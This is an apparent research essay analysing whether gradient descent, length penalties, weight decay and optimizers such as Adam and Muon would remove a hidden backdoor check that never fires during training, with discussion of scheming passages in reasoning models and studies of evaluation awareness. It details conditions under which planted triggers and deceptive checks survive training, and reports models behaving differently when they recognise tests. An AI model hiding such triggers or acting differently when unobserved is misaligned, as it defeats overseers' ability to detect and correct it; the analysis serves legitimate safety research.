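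Some networks can. In one design, the network runs repeatedly on its own output and gives, after each pass, a probability that it should stop there. With pₙ as the probability of stopping after pass n, Lₙ as the loss of the answer it would give then, and β as a price per pass, the training loss could be:

loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + … + β(p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + …)

The last bracket is the expected number of passes. It varies smoothly with the weights that set the probabilities, so gradient descent can reduce running time directly. Shavit had thought that an ordinary gradient couldn't adjust the number of passes, but a commenter pointed to this kind of method. Shavit worried that later passes could produce larger outputs to make up for the low probability of reaching them. The commenter doubted this would be easy, because all the passes share the same weights.

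The running-time penalty counts only whole passes, so a check that fits inside a pass the network already makes doesn't raise the loss. With β = 0.01, a check that needs an extra pass on every input raises the loss by 0.01.

Colognese's other proposal is early exit, which attaches an output to some or all of the intermediate layers and rewards the network for answering from an early one. This penalizes each additional layer, but the network can still check for a trigger before it exits. The Gaperon models combine the words of the trigger in their early layers, so a network that exited halfway through would already have combined them. Colognese also warns that an already deceptive network could withhold a key part of its answer in the early layers to gain more time.

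### Checks written out in words

Reasoning models are a more important case because they write out their thinking before they answer, and each token, or piece of text, takes a full run through the network. Writing "this might be a test, so I should be careful" takes about a dozen runs, which is much more computation than ten steps inside a single run. The model also controls how much it writes. If developers subtract a small amount of reward for each token, they apply an average-case speed prior to the model itself.

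*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* considers a model that writes a short scheming passage at the beginning of its reasoning and is then trained by reinforcement learning for about as long as DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. It gives a 75 percent probability that the passage would survive even with a mild length penalty, because of slack in training and the way the training method explores. This is a forecast about a proposed experiment, so it carries less weight than a result.

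If the penalty is 0.1 for every 1,000 tokens, a 50-token passage lowers the reward by 0.005 per answer. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the model gets half of its answers right, it would take about 20,000 answers with the passage and 20,000 without it for the standard error of the difference to fall to 0.005. A long training run can produce millions of answers, so the penalty could still have a cumulative effect, but only if the model sometimes leaves the passage out.

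Suppose the model writes the passage with probability p, and training adjusts a score s with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The penalty's contribution to the gradient of the expected reward is

−0.005 × p(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this is −0.00125. At p = 0.999 it is about −0.000005, or 250 times weaker. DeepSeek's method also scores each answer relative to other answers to the same question, so if all of them contain the passage, they all get the same 0.005 penalty and it cancels out. A habit present in nearly every answer is therefore hard to remove, even though it wastes tokens every time. The model could also shorten the passage gradually. A five-token version would get a tenth of the penalty and still contain the check.

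The forecast's author doesn't think speed explains why DeepSeek's models show no scheming in their ordinary training tasks. The author thinks a better explanation is that reasoning models start from human text, in which someone working hard at a math problem is rarely plotting something else, and that reinforcement learning changes the model too little to overcome that starting point. A commenter found the written reasoning less reassuring and pointed to an experimental OpenAI model that reasoned at length about how its answers would earn reward.

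That model comes from a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deceptive behavior. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that evaluation awareness, meaning recognition that a situation is a test, rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent over one training run aimed at capabilities. The result shows that this kind of training doesn't necessarily remove reasoning about whether the model is being tested, though it may not show that a check survived and grew under reinforcement learning despite the tokens it takes.

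The figure is only weak evidence about checks that never fire, however. The check in the removal argument gives the same answer on every training input and adds nothing to the reward. Reasoning about tests can be useful in training, because a guess about the grader may help the model satisfy it. If so, the reasoning earns enough reward to make up for its extra tokens, and a speed prior, which chooses between equally good programs, would not favor removing it. The figure also doesn't show what the model would do if it concluded that nobody was testing it, so there may be no payload behind the check. A fair test of the forecast would need a known length penalty and a passage that adds nothing to the reward.

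Results from 2026 vary widely with the model and the test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave six openly available models 1,000 prompts from an honesty test and collected three answers to each prompt. Another model rated each answer from 0 (no sign of awareness of being tested) to 3 (changing strategy because of the test). At least 93.9 percent of each model's answers got a 0, and between 0.07 and 0.2 percent got a 2 or a 3. The rating model had instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt.

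They also followed the Olmo 3 models through successive stages of training. In the larger model, the share of answers with any sign of awareness was 0.9 percent before fine-tuning, 3.4 percent after training on example answers and 6.1 percent after training for reasoning. The increase was all in answers scored 1, which means weak or ambiguous signs, although the overall rise looks like a smaller version of the one at OpenAI. The share of answers scored 2 or 3 fell from 0.53 percent to 0.13 percent, or from 16 answers to 4. In the smaller model, the overall share peaked after training on example answers and was slightly lower at the end.

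Frontier models sometimes say more often that they are being tested. According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model said this so often. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which studies whether models exploit loopholes in their tasks, reports an "extremely low" rate for frontier models in its own tests. The researchers treat that rate as a lower bound, since a model may be aware of a test without writing it down.

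It is also uncertain whether the statements affect what models do. In some cases, when Anthropic suppressed them in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model was more likely to take harmful actions in scenarios built to tempt it. OpenAI and Apollo found that adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often their models acted covertly. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also cites a 2026 experiment on open reasoning models in which adding or removing such statements had at most small effects on the answers.

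A model can stop writing about a test and still recognize it. Heidari and colleagues found a signal inside all six models that separated test prompts from ordinary conversations, but on individual prompts it hardly predicted whether the model would mention being tested. A length penalty might therefore make such statements less frequent without removing the recognition, which would take place in runs of the network that the model has to make anyway.

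## The gradient that reaches a check which never fires

The running time of an ordinary network doesn't depend on its weights, so gradient descent can change a check only through the training loss or weight decay. The one-unit model f(x) = g(x) + a·φ(w·x − b) is simple enough to show how much each changes the check.

### Three gradients

Let z = w·x − b be the number that enters the activation function, and let r be the rate at which the loss on one input rises with f(x). If f(x) is a text predictor's score for one word, and the predictor gives that word probability p, then r is p − 1 when the word comes next and p when it doesn't. If p is 0.2, for example, r is either −0.8 or 0.2.

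The chain rule gives the gradients of the training loss L for the three parts of the unit:

∂L/∂a = average of r·φ(z)

∂L/∂w = average of r·a·φ′(z)·x

∂L/∂b = −average of r·a·φ′(z)

Each average is over the training inputs, and φ′ is the slope of the activation function. For the ReLU, φ(z) and φ′(z) are both zero whenever z is negative. In the running example, ordinary inputs give z between −9 and −3, so every term in the three averages is zero, and all three gradients are exactly zero however large a is. The network still multiplies w by x and subtracts b on every input, but the result doesn't affect the loss.

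The layers before the check also get no gradient through this unit, because the gradient that flows back to them is r·a·φ′(z)·w, which is zero. In Khilar's model, the layers that combine the pieces of "Quartz ledger:" would get no gradient this way, but they could get one from other units that use the same signal.

Many recent language models use a gated design, in which a unit's output is a·φ(w·x − b)·(u·x), where u is a second list of weights. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the gradients for this design. If the gate φ is a ReLU and stays closed, the gradients for a, u and w are all zero, so gating doesn't change the result.

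Researchers have long regarded it as a defect of the ReLU that a unit that never fires can't learn. The 2022 review *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* quotes an early warning about this from the paper that proposed the leaky ReLU, a variant with a small slope for negative inputs.

### Units that stay silent

Large networks contain many units that look like checks that never fire. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) examined a model with 66 billion parameters and found layers in which more than 70 percent of the units never activated on a large and varied collection of text. The paper suggests that these units may either be impossible to activate or respond to patterns too rare to appear in the collection. Their activity on ordinary text can't show which explanation is right.

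Silent units can become active again even though their own weights get no gradient. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) shows this in a toy model and concludes that ReLU units rarely stay dead throughout training. In a deep network, this can happen when updates to earlier layers change x, which may push some ordinary inputs over the threshold. The unit then affects the loss again and gets a gradient.

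Inactive units may rarely recover in practice. Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, trained an image classifier with 3,904 units and counted the inactive ones during training. The number jumped early, and only a very small share of the inactive units later showed signs of recovery.

They also tested whether the randomness of training matters. Gradient descent is noisy because it estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. In small networks trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, this noise alone silenced about as many units as normal training did, while random noise added to every weight silenced far fewer. The researchers suggest that batch noise affects only the units that are still active, because the others have zero gradients in every batch. The randomness of a long training run therefore doesn't scramble the weights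 of a hidden check whose ReLU never fires during training.

A developer can deliberately scramble the weights of a check that never fires. Cetin and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and added a penalty on activations, which left over 30 percent of its units inactive. In one variant, if a gate stayed closed throughout a training step, they then moved its weights 10 percent of the way towards fresh random values. This almost eliminated inactive units. Average accuracy on seven tests was 46.6 percent, compared with 46.2 percent without the procedure. If a hidden check's gate stayed closed for 22 steps in a row, its weights would keep only about a tenth of their original values. The procedure would also destroy units that detect something useful but very rare. Jermyn's penalty had the same problem with rarely used gates. No harm appeared in the tests, although they may not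 have covered such rare cases.

### Leakage from smooth activation functions

With a GELU or SiLU, a silent check isn't completely disconnected from the loss. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, defined the GELU as z multiplied by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The SiLU has the same form with the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) in place of that probability, as *Three Decades of Activations* (2024) explains in its survey of 400 activation functions. Both factors approach zero as z becomes more negative, but at very different rates:

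| Distance below threshold | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.14 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.000000006 | −0.015 |
| 9 | 0 | −0.000000000000000001 | −0.001 |

Six units below the threshold, a SiLU leaks about 2.5 million times as much as a GELU. A GELU leaks almost 700,000 times as much 3 units below the threshold as it does 6 units below, so a few inputs unusually close to the threshold can account for nearly all of its leakage.

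How a developer computes the function can also matter. The survey gives a common approximation to the GELU that uses the logistic function of 1.702·z. At 6 below the threshold, this approximation leaks about −0.0002, 37,000 times as much as the exact GELU.

To see what leakage does to the loss, suppose that g is fixed and a grows from zero. For small effects, the loss changes by

a × average of r·φ(z) + ½a² × average of p(1 − p)·φ(z)²

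where r and p now describe the predictor without the check. If g is already optimal, no correction that depends on x can improve its predictions. For any given x, r then averages to zero, and so does the first term. Only the second term remains, which is proportional to a² times a weighted mean of φ². The pressure against the check is therefore second-order, and halving the leakage cuts it to a quarter.

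Because p(1 − p) is at most ¼, a SiLU check with a = 0.5 and every ordinary input six units below the threshold raises the average loss by at most 0.000007 per token. The same calculation for a GELU check gives about 10⁻¹⁸. Cetin and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with ReLU and SiLU gates and got final losses of 2.255 and 2.240, respectively. They describe these losses as equivalent, yet the gap is about 2,000 times larger than the most the SiLU check could add.

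The resulting gradient for a is at most 0.000055 × a. Weight decay with λ = 0.1 shrinks a as if the gradient were 0.1 × a, which is about 1,800 times larger. With plain gradient descent, the leakage would hardly matter.

Training can also correct the leakage by adjusting the rest of the network, which is easier than shrinking a. At z = −6, the check lowers the word's score by 0.0074, and the rest of the network can add 0.0074 back, for instance by changing a single constant in the output layer. The leakage varies slightly from input to input, so a constant can't cancel it fully, but a large network can probably learn to offset a small smooth curve. Once the whole predictor f is optimal with the check in place, r averages to zero and the check gets no gradient.

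### When leakage becomes useful

Real predictors aren't optimal, so the first term in the formula isn't zero. Suppose g gives the word a probability one percentage point too high on ordinary inputs. Then r averages 0.01, and at a leakage of −0.0148 the gradient for a is about −0.00015. Because this gradient is negative, gradient descent increases a. The leakage lowers a score that was too high, so strengthening the check improves the ordinary predictions.

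This gradient is more than five times as large as the second-order pressure when a = 0.5. The two balance when the average error is about 0.2 percentage points. If the word's probability were too low instead of too high, the gradient would shrink a and could even make it negative, so that the trigger would lower the word's score.

Leakage therefore gives training a way to change the check, but the direction depends on what mistakes the rest of the network makes. These changes also affect triggered inputs. Raising a by 0.1 lowers an ordinary score by only 0.0015 at z = −6, but raises the triggered score by 0.4. The strength of the payload could therefore drift a long way while training makes tiny improvements to ordinary predictions. If the unit comes to help slightly on ordinary inputs, removing it would slightly raise the loss. The check would then share its parts with useful computation,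 which would weaken the argument that training removes it.

### How Adam rescales small gradients

These comparisons assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with a version of the optimizer Adam. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square. It then changes the weight by

−η × m / (√v + ε)

*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) lists the usual settings, in which m keeps 90 percent of its old value at each step, v keeps 99.9 percent, and ε is 10⁻⁸.

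If the gradient is G at every step, Adam's m approaches G and its √v approaches the size of G. The weight then moves by about η per step, whether G is 0.01 or 0.00001. If the gradient fluctuates, the average movement per step is roughly η times the ratio of the gradient's mean to its typical size. So a small gradient can have a large effect if it always has the same sign.

This could make SiLU leakage matter after all. In the most favorable case for removal, g is optimal and fixed, the word has a probability of one half, and each batch contains a million tokens, about the number Cetin and colleagues used. With a = 0.5, the gradient for a averages 0.0000275 and varies randomly between batches by about 0.0000074. That is consistent enough for Adam to move a at nearly full speed, so with η = 0.0001, a would get close to zero in somewhat over 5,000 steps.

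But Adam also speeds up every other correction. At η = 0.0001 per step, an output constant could add the missing 0.0074 in 74 steps, long before a had changed much. Training could also shift w or b slightly so that ordinary inputs fall further below the threshold. Most words have a probability far below one half on most tokens, which weakens the signal relative to the noise. I expect the other corrections to happen first in a large network, but this is a guess from step sizes, not an experimental result.

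With an exact GELU, if every ordinary input is six units below the threshold, the gradient for a is at most 0.000000006, which is smaller than ε. Adam still takes a much larger step than plain gradient descent would, but ε keeps it below 40 percent of η. If g is optimal, the average gradient is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the step is less than a billionth of η. The leakage may also be too small to change the prediction. Standard 32-bit numbers near 1 are about 0.0000001 apart, so adding 0.000000003 to a score of that size leaves it unchanged.

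### False firings

A check can also affect the loss by firing on ordinary inputs. If it fires falsely on a fraction α of training tokens and each false firing raises the loss by C, the average loss rises by αC. For example, if α is one in a million and C is 2, the increase is 0.000002 per token.

For a ReLU check that is silent on all other inputs, false firings are the only source of gradient from the loss. They give training a reason to change the check, but changing it doesn't have to mean removing it. Suppose that an ordinary input gives w·x = 6.5 in the running example, where b = 6 and a = 0.5. The check fires with z = 0.5 and raises the score of a wrong word. Training can respond in three ways:

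- It can shrink a. To cancel the effect completely, a has to go to zero, which also removes the hidden behavior.
- It can raise b to 6.5. The triggered input still passes the threshold by 3.5, so its effect on the score falls from 2 to 1.75.
- It can turn w away from the ordinary input. If the two inputs overlap by half, w·x falls by 0.5 on the ordinary input and by 0.25 on the triggered one, which leaves an effect of 1.875.

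The gradients favor the last two. On this input, the gradient for a is r × 0.5, because z = 0.5, and it shrinks as the input gets closer to the threshold. The gradient for b is −r × 0.5, because a = 0.5, and it doesn't depend on how far the input passed the threshold. The gradient for w is r·a·x, so a step along it lowers w·x in proportion to the sum of the squared activations. In a layer with 4,096 activations of size 0.1, that sum is about 41, so the change through w is about 41 times as large as the change through b.

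If plain gradient descent takes small steps until this false firing stops, a falls by only about 1 percent, from 0.5 to 0.494. Nearly all of the correction comes from changes to w. With half overlap, the effect on a triggered input of the same size falls from 2 to about 1.85. The check then no longer fires on the training data, so the gradient returns to zero. Training has made the check more precise, but more than 90 percent of the hidden effect remains.

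Doubling the payload strength a doubles the gradients for b and w, but the gradient for a is r·z, and r can never exceed 1 for a text predictor. So a more harmful payload leads to faster sharpening, while the direct pressure to shrink the payload stays limited.

Removal is more likely when the false firings closely resemble the real trigger. If an ordinary input produces exactly the same activations x as a triggered one, no choice of w or b can separate them, and any fix within this unit also weakens the hidden behavior. Earlier layers could still learn to tell the two inputs apart, but training on clean data doesn't reward them for preserving the trigger, so whether they do depends on which changes reduce the loss fastest. In at least one experiment on planted triggers, adversarial training made the model recognize the trigger more precisely instead of removing the hidden behavior.

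Adam would often correct a single false firing quickly. If the gradients have been zero for a long time and one firing produces a gradient G, m becomes 0.1 × G and √v becomes about 0.03 × G. The first step is therefore about 3η whatever the size of G, and the running average keeps moving the weight for many more steps, for a total of about 32η. With η = 0.0001, each weight in w moves by 0.0032, and across 4,096 activations of size 0.1 this lowers w·x by about 1.3. The false firing passed the threshold by only 0.5, so one occurrence could be enough to stop it, while changing a by less than 1 percent.

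The correction from one false firing is weaker in very large batches because the gradient from one token is divided by the number of tokens. In a batch of a million, the gradient for each weight in w could be around 0.000000025. Adam's ε then limits the total movement to about 2η, which lowers w·x by less than 0.1. Correcting the problem would take several false firings.

If false firings are rare enough, even this correction never happens. If a check fires falsely at a rate of α per token, a run with N training tokens has an expected αN false firings, and the chance of having none is about e^(−αN). That chance is 37 percent when α = 1/N and 90 percent when α is a tenth of that. Cetin and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens, so a check would probably get no correction if α were well below one in 30 billion. Fine-tuning uses far fewer tokens. A run of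 3,000 steps with 100,000 tokens each has 300 million, so it would probably not correct a check that fires falsely once in several billion tokens. How small α can be depends largely on the network's width, because a wider layer has more room to keep the trigger apart from everything else.

### Weight decay on a silent check

If a ReLU check never fires in training, weight decay is the only force that changes its weights. PyTorch's *AdamW*, a widely used implementation of Adam with weight decay, follows the shrinking rule given earlier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives λ = 0.1 as the typical value for language models. With η = 0.0001, a weight with no other gradient has fallen after t steps to

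e^(−0.00001·t)

of its original size, which gives the half-life of about 69,000 steps mentioned earlier. Fine-tuning for 3,000 steps removes about 3 percent of it. PyTorch's own default settings, a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 0.01, have the same product and therefore the same half-life.

The behavior weakens faster than any single weight because its effect on the score depends on both a and w. If weight decay shrinks a, w and b in equal proportion, the triggered effect falls by about 6 percent in 3,000 steps and halves in about 35,000. The check still fires on the same inputs because w·x − b keeps its sign.

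Developers often exempt constants such as b from weight decay. As w shrinks and b stays at 6, the triggered input moves closer to the threshold. The effect falls by about 10 percent in 3,000 steps and by half in about 18,000. After about 51,000 steps, w·x on the triggered input has dropped from 10 to 6 and the check stops firing. A trigger that starts further from the threshold lasts longer. If w·x started at 100, the check would keep firing for about 281,000 steps.

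Whether this is fast enough depends on when the check forms. Cetin and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model with a peak learning rate of 0.001, which then fell along a cosine curve over 30,000 steps. If the curve ends at zero, a weight that has no gradient from the beginning shrinks to about 22 percent of its initial size, so pretraining could substantially weaken a check that has not fired since early on. A check that forms with 3,000 steps left would lose only about 0.25 percent of the size of its weights, because the learning rate is already close to zero.

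PyTorch treats a zero gradient differently from a missing one. If a weight's gradient is zero, the optimizer still takes its step, including weight decay. If the gradient is missing, the optimizer skips the weight. So freezing some layers during fine-tuning also stops weight decay from acting on any check inside them.

How developers combine weight decay with Adam matters much more. In plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to L2 regularization, which adds a penalty on squared weights to the loss. Loshchilov and Hutter showed that the two differ under Adam. L2 regularization adds λ times each weight to that weight's gradient, and Adam then rescales the sum, so weights with large gradients are penalized less than the developer intended.

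A check that never fires gets its only gradient from the penalty. Adam rescales that gradient to a step of about the learning rate η, almost regardless of the penalty's strength λ. At η = 0.0001, a weight of 0.02, the standard deviation of the initial weights in Cetin and colleagues' models, would mostly disappear within about 1,000 steps. A payload weight of 0.5 would take roughly 5,000. AdamW subtracts the decay separately, without rescaling it, so the same weights take tens of thousands of steps to halve.

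So the older method would put much more pressure on a silent check than its replacement. But Loshchilov and Hutter introduced the newer method because it gave better results, including a 15 percent relative improvement in test error on image classification. Applying the older penalty to every weight might therefore make models worse. A developer could instead apply it only to units that haven't fired for a long time, though this would have the same problem as the reset procedure with useful units that rarely fire.

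Normalization layers can reduce the effect of weight decay. They rescale activations to a standard size, so shrinking the weights that feed them may not change their output. Batch normalization, which the image classifiers of Dufort-Labbé and colleagues used, subtracts a unit's average input and divides by its standard deviation. If w shrinks by half, so does the standard deviation, and the result stays the same. Weight decay can then weaken the check only through a, or through the separate scale and offset that the layer applies afterwards. Many language models instead normalize the whole vector of activations before each block. The loss holds useful weights in place, and these keep the vector large while a check that never fires shrinks, so the check still becomes weaker relative to the rest. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) describes another method, AdamC, which corrects the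 decay on the assumption that every linear layer except the output layer is normalized.

### How cheap a distant trigger can be

So far, we have considered how weight decay acts on a check that nothing in training supports. When the training data includes triggered examples, as it does when someone plants a backdoor, the loss rewards the check, and weight decay affects which version of the check the model tends to learn. The relevant quantity is the smallest set of weights that produces a given effect.

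Measure the margin m as a distance in activation space, so that a triggered input lies m beyond the threshold along the direction of w. To raise the score by h, the weights must satisfy a × ‖w‖ × m = h, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. A penalty on squared weights adds

½(a² + ‖w‖²)

for this unit, multiplied by λ. Since a² + ‖w‖² is never less than 2 × a × ‖w‖, the unit costs at least

λ × h/m

and reaches this minimum when a and ‖w‖ are equal. In the running example with ‖w‖ = 1, h is 2 and m is 4, so the minimum is 0.5λ. The original weights cost 0.625λ. Ten times the margin reduces the minimum to 0.05λ.

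Suppose λ is 0.001 and triggered tokens make up 0.02 percent of the training data, as in the mixture Antoun and colleagues used. If the check reduces the loss by at most 2 units on each triggered token, it reduces the average loss by at most 0.0004. At a margin of 4, the decay penalty is at least 0.0005, so the check isn't worth keeping. At a margin of 40, the penalty is 0.00005, and the check is easily worth keeping. This comparison is exact only when the decay acts as a penalty in the loss, as it does in plain gradient descent. AdamW rescales the gradients from the loss but not the decay, so a check for a rare trigger with consistent gradients may survive more easily.

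Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, extend this from one unit to a whole function. They consider ReLU networks with one input, one hidden layer and as many units as needed, and ask how small the sum of squared weights can be for a given function f. The answer is the larger of two quantities:

∫ |f″(x)| dx and |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)|

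The integral adds up every change in the function's slope. A check that is flat up to its threshold and then rises by h over a distance m has one change of slope, of size h/m, so both quantities equal h/m. This matches the minimum for one unit, so using more units can't lower it.

They also show that if training has to fit a set of points exactly with the smallest weights, no solution is better than joining neighboring points with straight lines. In the running example, the highest ordinary input is at 3 and the trigger is at 10. The check with the smallest penalty therefore starts to rise at 3 instead of 6, which lowers the penalty from 0.5 to 2/7, or about 0.29. Weight decay thus favors a threshold close to the ordinary inputs, while false firings push it away from them. The threshold itself adds no penalty in this analysis because b is exempt. Savarese and colleagues note that penalizing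 b would substantially change their results. Some recent models, including those of Cetin and colleagues, have no constants in these layers, so the threshold has to come from w, which increases the penalty.

A trigger that lies between ordinary inputs requires a much larger total change in slope. If ordinary inputs occur at 3 and 5 and the trigger is at 4, the function must rise by 2 over a distance of 1, fall by 2 over the next, and then become flat again. Its slope changes by 2, then 4, then 2, for a total of 8, which is 28 times the total for the trigger at 10. The same holds for any trigger that differs from ordinary inputs only in having an intermediate amount of some property.

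With many inputs, the trigger can be far from ordinary inputs in one direction even when it looks ordinary in all the others. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (Ongie et al., 2019) extends the result to this case, with a formula that roughly measures how sharply the function bends across flat slices of the input space in every direction. In a network with one hidden layer, a check that depends on a single direction still adds about h/m to the weight penalty. A check that fires only in a small region surrounded by ordinary inputs has to bend in many directions. Training with weight decay should therefore favor triggers that stand out along one direction, if the layers before the check can provide such a direction.

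## The space a check takes up and how small it can be

A check that never fires gets no gradient from the loss, but it still occupies part of the network. One of the two ways Carlsmith says a check can worsen training is by taking up a unit that could have improved predictions. To estimate how much pressure this creates to remove the check, it helps to measure how much space a feature or unit uses and how much that space could improve predictions if used for something else.

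### Capacity and its price

When a layer is in superposition, its feature directions can't all be at right angles, so reading one feature picks up some of the others. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a dimension each feature gets. If Wᵢ is the vector that stores feature i, its capacity is

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

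The sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and any overlap lowers it. For example, take three vectors of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The dot product of each pair is −½, so each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. The three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions in the plane. The capacities in a layer cannot add up to more than its number of dimensions.

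A layer with too few dimensions therefore can't give every feature its own. Scherlis and colleagues show that when the loss is as low as possible, every partly stored feature has the same marginal value, meaning that a little more capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for each. A feature gets no capacity if its marginal value is below this shared value even when it has none. A feature whose marginal value is still above the shared value when it has a full dimension gets exactly one dimension, which it shares with no other feature.

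### Six features in three dimensions

Scherlis and colleagues work this out for a small network that has to predict

y = v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + v₃x₃² + …

Each x is a feature and each v is its importance. The network has a few hidden units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the features and squares it, and the output adds up the squares and a constant. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their kurtosis K, the average of x⁴, is high for features that are usually zero. If a feature is zero except on a fraction p of inputs, where its value is uniformly distributed, K is 1.8/p. The average squared error is then

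loss = (K − 1) Σᵢ (nᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where nᵢ is the squared length of Wᵢ and the second sum covers all pairs of different features. The first term penalizes giving a feature the wrong weight, and the second penalizes interference.

Suppose a network with three hidden units represents six features, each with importance 1 and a kurtosis of 10, which means each is active on 18 percent of inputs. Each feature gets half a dimension. The best squared length is 9/11, or about 0.82, and the loss is about 9.82. A network that always predicted the average would have a loss of 54.

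The marginal value of capacity in this model is 2(n/C)², or about 5.36 per dimension, since n/C is about 1.64. At that value, a seventh feature would get no capacity if its importance were below 0.36, and a dimension of its own if its importance were above about 2.08.

If we add a trigger feature that is zero on every training input, the network always multiplies the trigger's vector by zero, so the vector doesn't affect the training loss. It can have any length and can overlap with the other six. The formula for capacity would count this overlap against the other features, but the overlap causes no interference until the trigger appears.

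The loss rises more if one of the three hidden units responds only to the trigger. The six ordinary features then have to share the other two units, so each gets a third of a dimension and the loss rises from 9.82 to about 16.62. This increase of 6.80 is 12.6 percent of the 54 that the network could at best explain. It is larger than 5.36 because losing a dimension raises the loss more when fewer dimensions remain.

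A real layer is much larger. With 32,768 such features and 16,384 hidden units, a silent reader still adds 5.36 to the loss, but the total loss is about 53,600, so the increase is only 0.01 percent. Sparser features also reduce the reader's relative effect. If each of the six features is active on one input in a thousand, the layer loses about 0.11 percent of the explainable variance to a silent reader instead of 12.6 percent. The space a check takes up in a wide layer with sparse features therefore raises the loss very little, by an amount similar in size to the differences that Carlsmith expected to disappear in the noise of training.

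### When the cost becomes a pressure

The increase of 6.80 is the difference between two networks that each have the best possible weights. Whether gradient descent reclaims the unit depends on the shape of the loss around the current network.

If the reader is a ReLU unit well below its threshold on every ordinary input, small changes to its weights don't change the loss. *Gradient descent provably escapes saddle points* (2022) uses this fact in its proof for networks with one hidden layer. *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks* (2024) shows that a path that lowers the loss from a point with zero gradient has to change particular units, which it calls escape neurons. In networks that start from tiny weights, these are small units that still respond to some inputs. A reader that is inactive on every ordinary input can't be an escape neuron, even if the network would do better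 by using it for something else.

The squaring units in the model of Scherlis and colleagues have no threshold, so a unit outputs zero on all ordinary inputs only if its weights for all six ordinary features are exactly zero. Let u be a small vector of these six weights, in a pattern that the other two units don't already cover. According to the loss formula, moving the weights from zero to u changes the loss by about −8.3 × ‖u‖². The gradient is zero at u = 0, but any such small step reduces the loss, so this point is a saddle.

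Near the saddle, plain gradient descent multiplies u by 1 + 16.6η at each step. At η = 0.0001, u grows a thousandfold in about 4,200 steps, and the reader starts to do ordinary work. This growth can't start on its own if u is exactly zero, because the unit then outputs zero on every training example and even the randomness of the batches has no effect on it. Rounding errors, changes in earlier layers or noise added to the weights could start it. Weights that start at random values are almost never exactly zero.

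Leaving a saddle can still take a long time. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) explains that small units near a saddle change direction much faster than they grow, so they turn in a useful direction before growing much. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) reports that, in experiments with small initial weights, units that became inactive early stayed inactive after the network left one saddle, until it reached the next. The paper doesn't prove that this always happens.

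Reusing the unit that detects the trigger for ordinary features also doesn't remove its response to the trigger. The gradient for the trigger's weight includes the trigger's value as a factor, and this value is zero throughout training, so only weight decay shrinks the weight. On a triggered input the unit still adds to the output, but its activation now also depends on the ordinary features. Because the unit is now active on ordinary inputs, a payload that starts whenever the unit is active will start on those inputs too, and these false firings create training pressure to change the check.

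The space a check takes up therefore puts training pressure on it only if the check already responds slightly to ordinary inputs and the layer is short of room. Checks that use smooth activation functions tend to respond slightly, because these functions leak a small output below the threshold. A ReLU check outputs exactly zero on ordinary inputs if they stay well below its threshold.

### Unused units in language models

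*Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found layers in which most units never fired, which suggests that training does not put strong pressure on models to eliminate idle units. It also found units that fired only at the first few positions in a text, across every kind of text it tested. These units resemble a check because they are idle on nearly every token and respond to one simple property. Unlike a hidden trigger, the first position occurs in every training text, so these units could receive a gradient throughout training.

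Newer models seem to have fewer dead units, although this depends on what counts as dead. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found consistently few in the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and more in the early layers of Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B. The paper suggests that the SiLU explains the low counts. But a SiLU unit still gives small nonzero outputs for negative inputs, so it can do nothing useful and not be counted as dead. A low count may therefore not mean that the layer is using all its units.

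The optimizer can also affect how quickly individual units change. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) examines Muon, now a popular optimizer for large language models. Muon takes the matrix of averaged gradients for a layer and keeps its directions but makes them all equally strong. Each row of the matrix belongs to one unit. When a layer has more units than incoming activations, some rows of the update can be much shorter than others. A unit with a short row changes slowly, which can keep its gradients weak and its later updates small. Dewulf and colleagues call a unit dead if this persists throughout training.

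They found dead units in every open Muon-trained model they examined, mostly in the early layers. In one of these models, Rnj-1, fewer than 0.1 percent of the units after layer ten were dead. More than 99 percent of the dead units were dead on every dataset they tried, which makes it less likely that these units fire only on some uncommon kind of text. The networks' fine-grained experts, small subnetworks that each handle some of the tokens, had no dead units.

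Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, but Muon works on the whole matrix, so a silent check's weak gradient can stay weak if other units have stronger gradients in the same directions. If a ReLU check never fires, its row of the gradient matrix is zero, and so is Muon's update for it.

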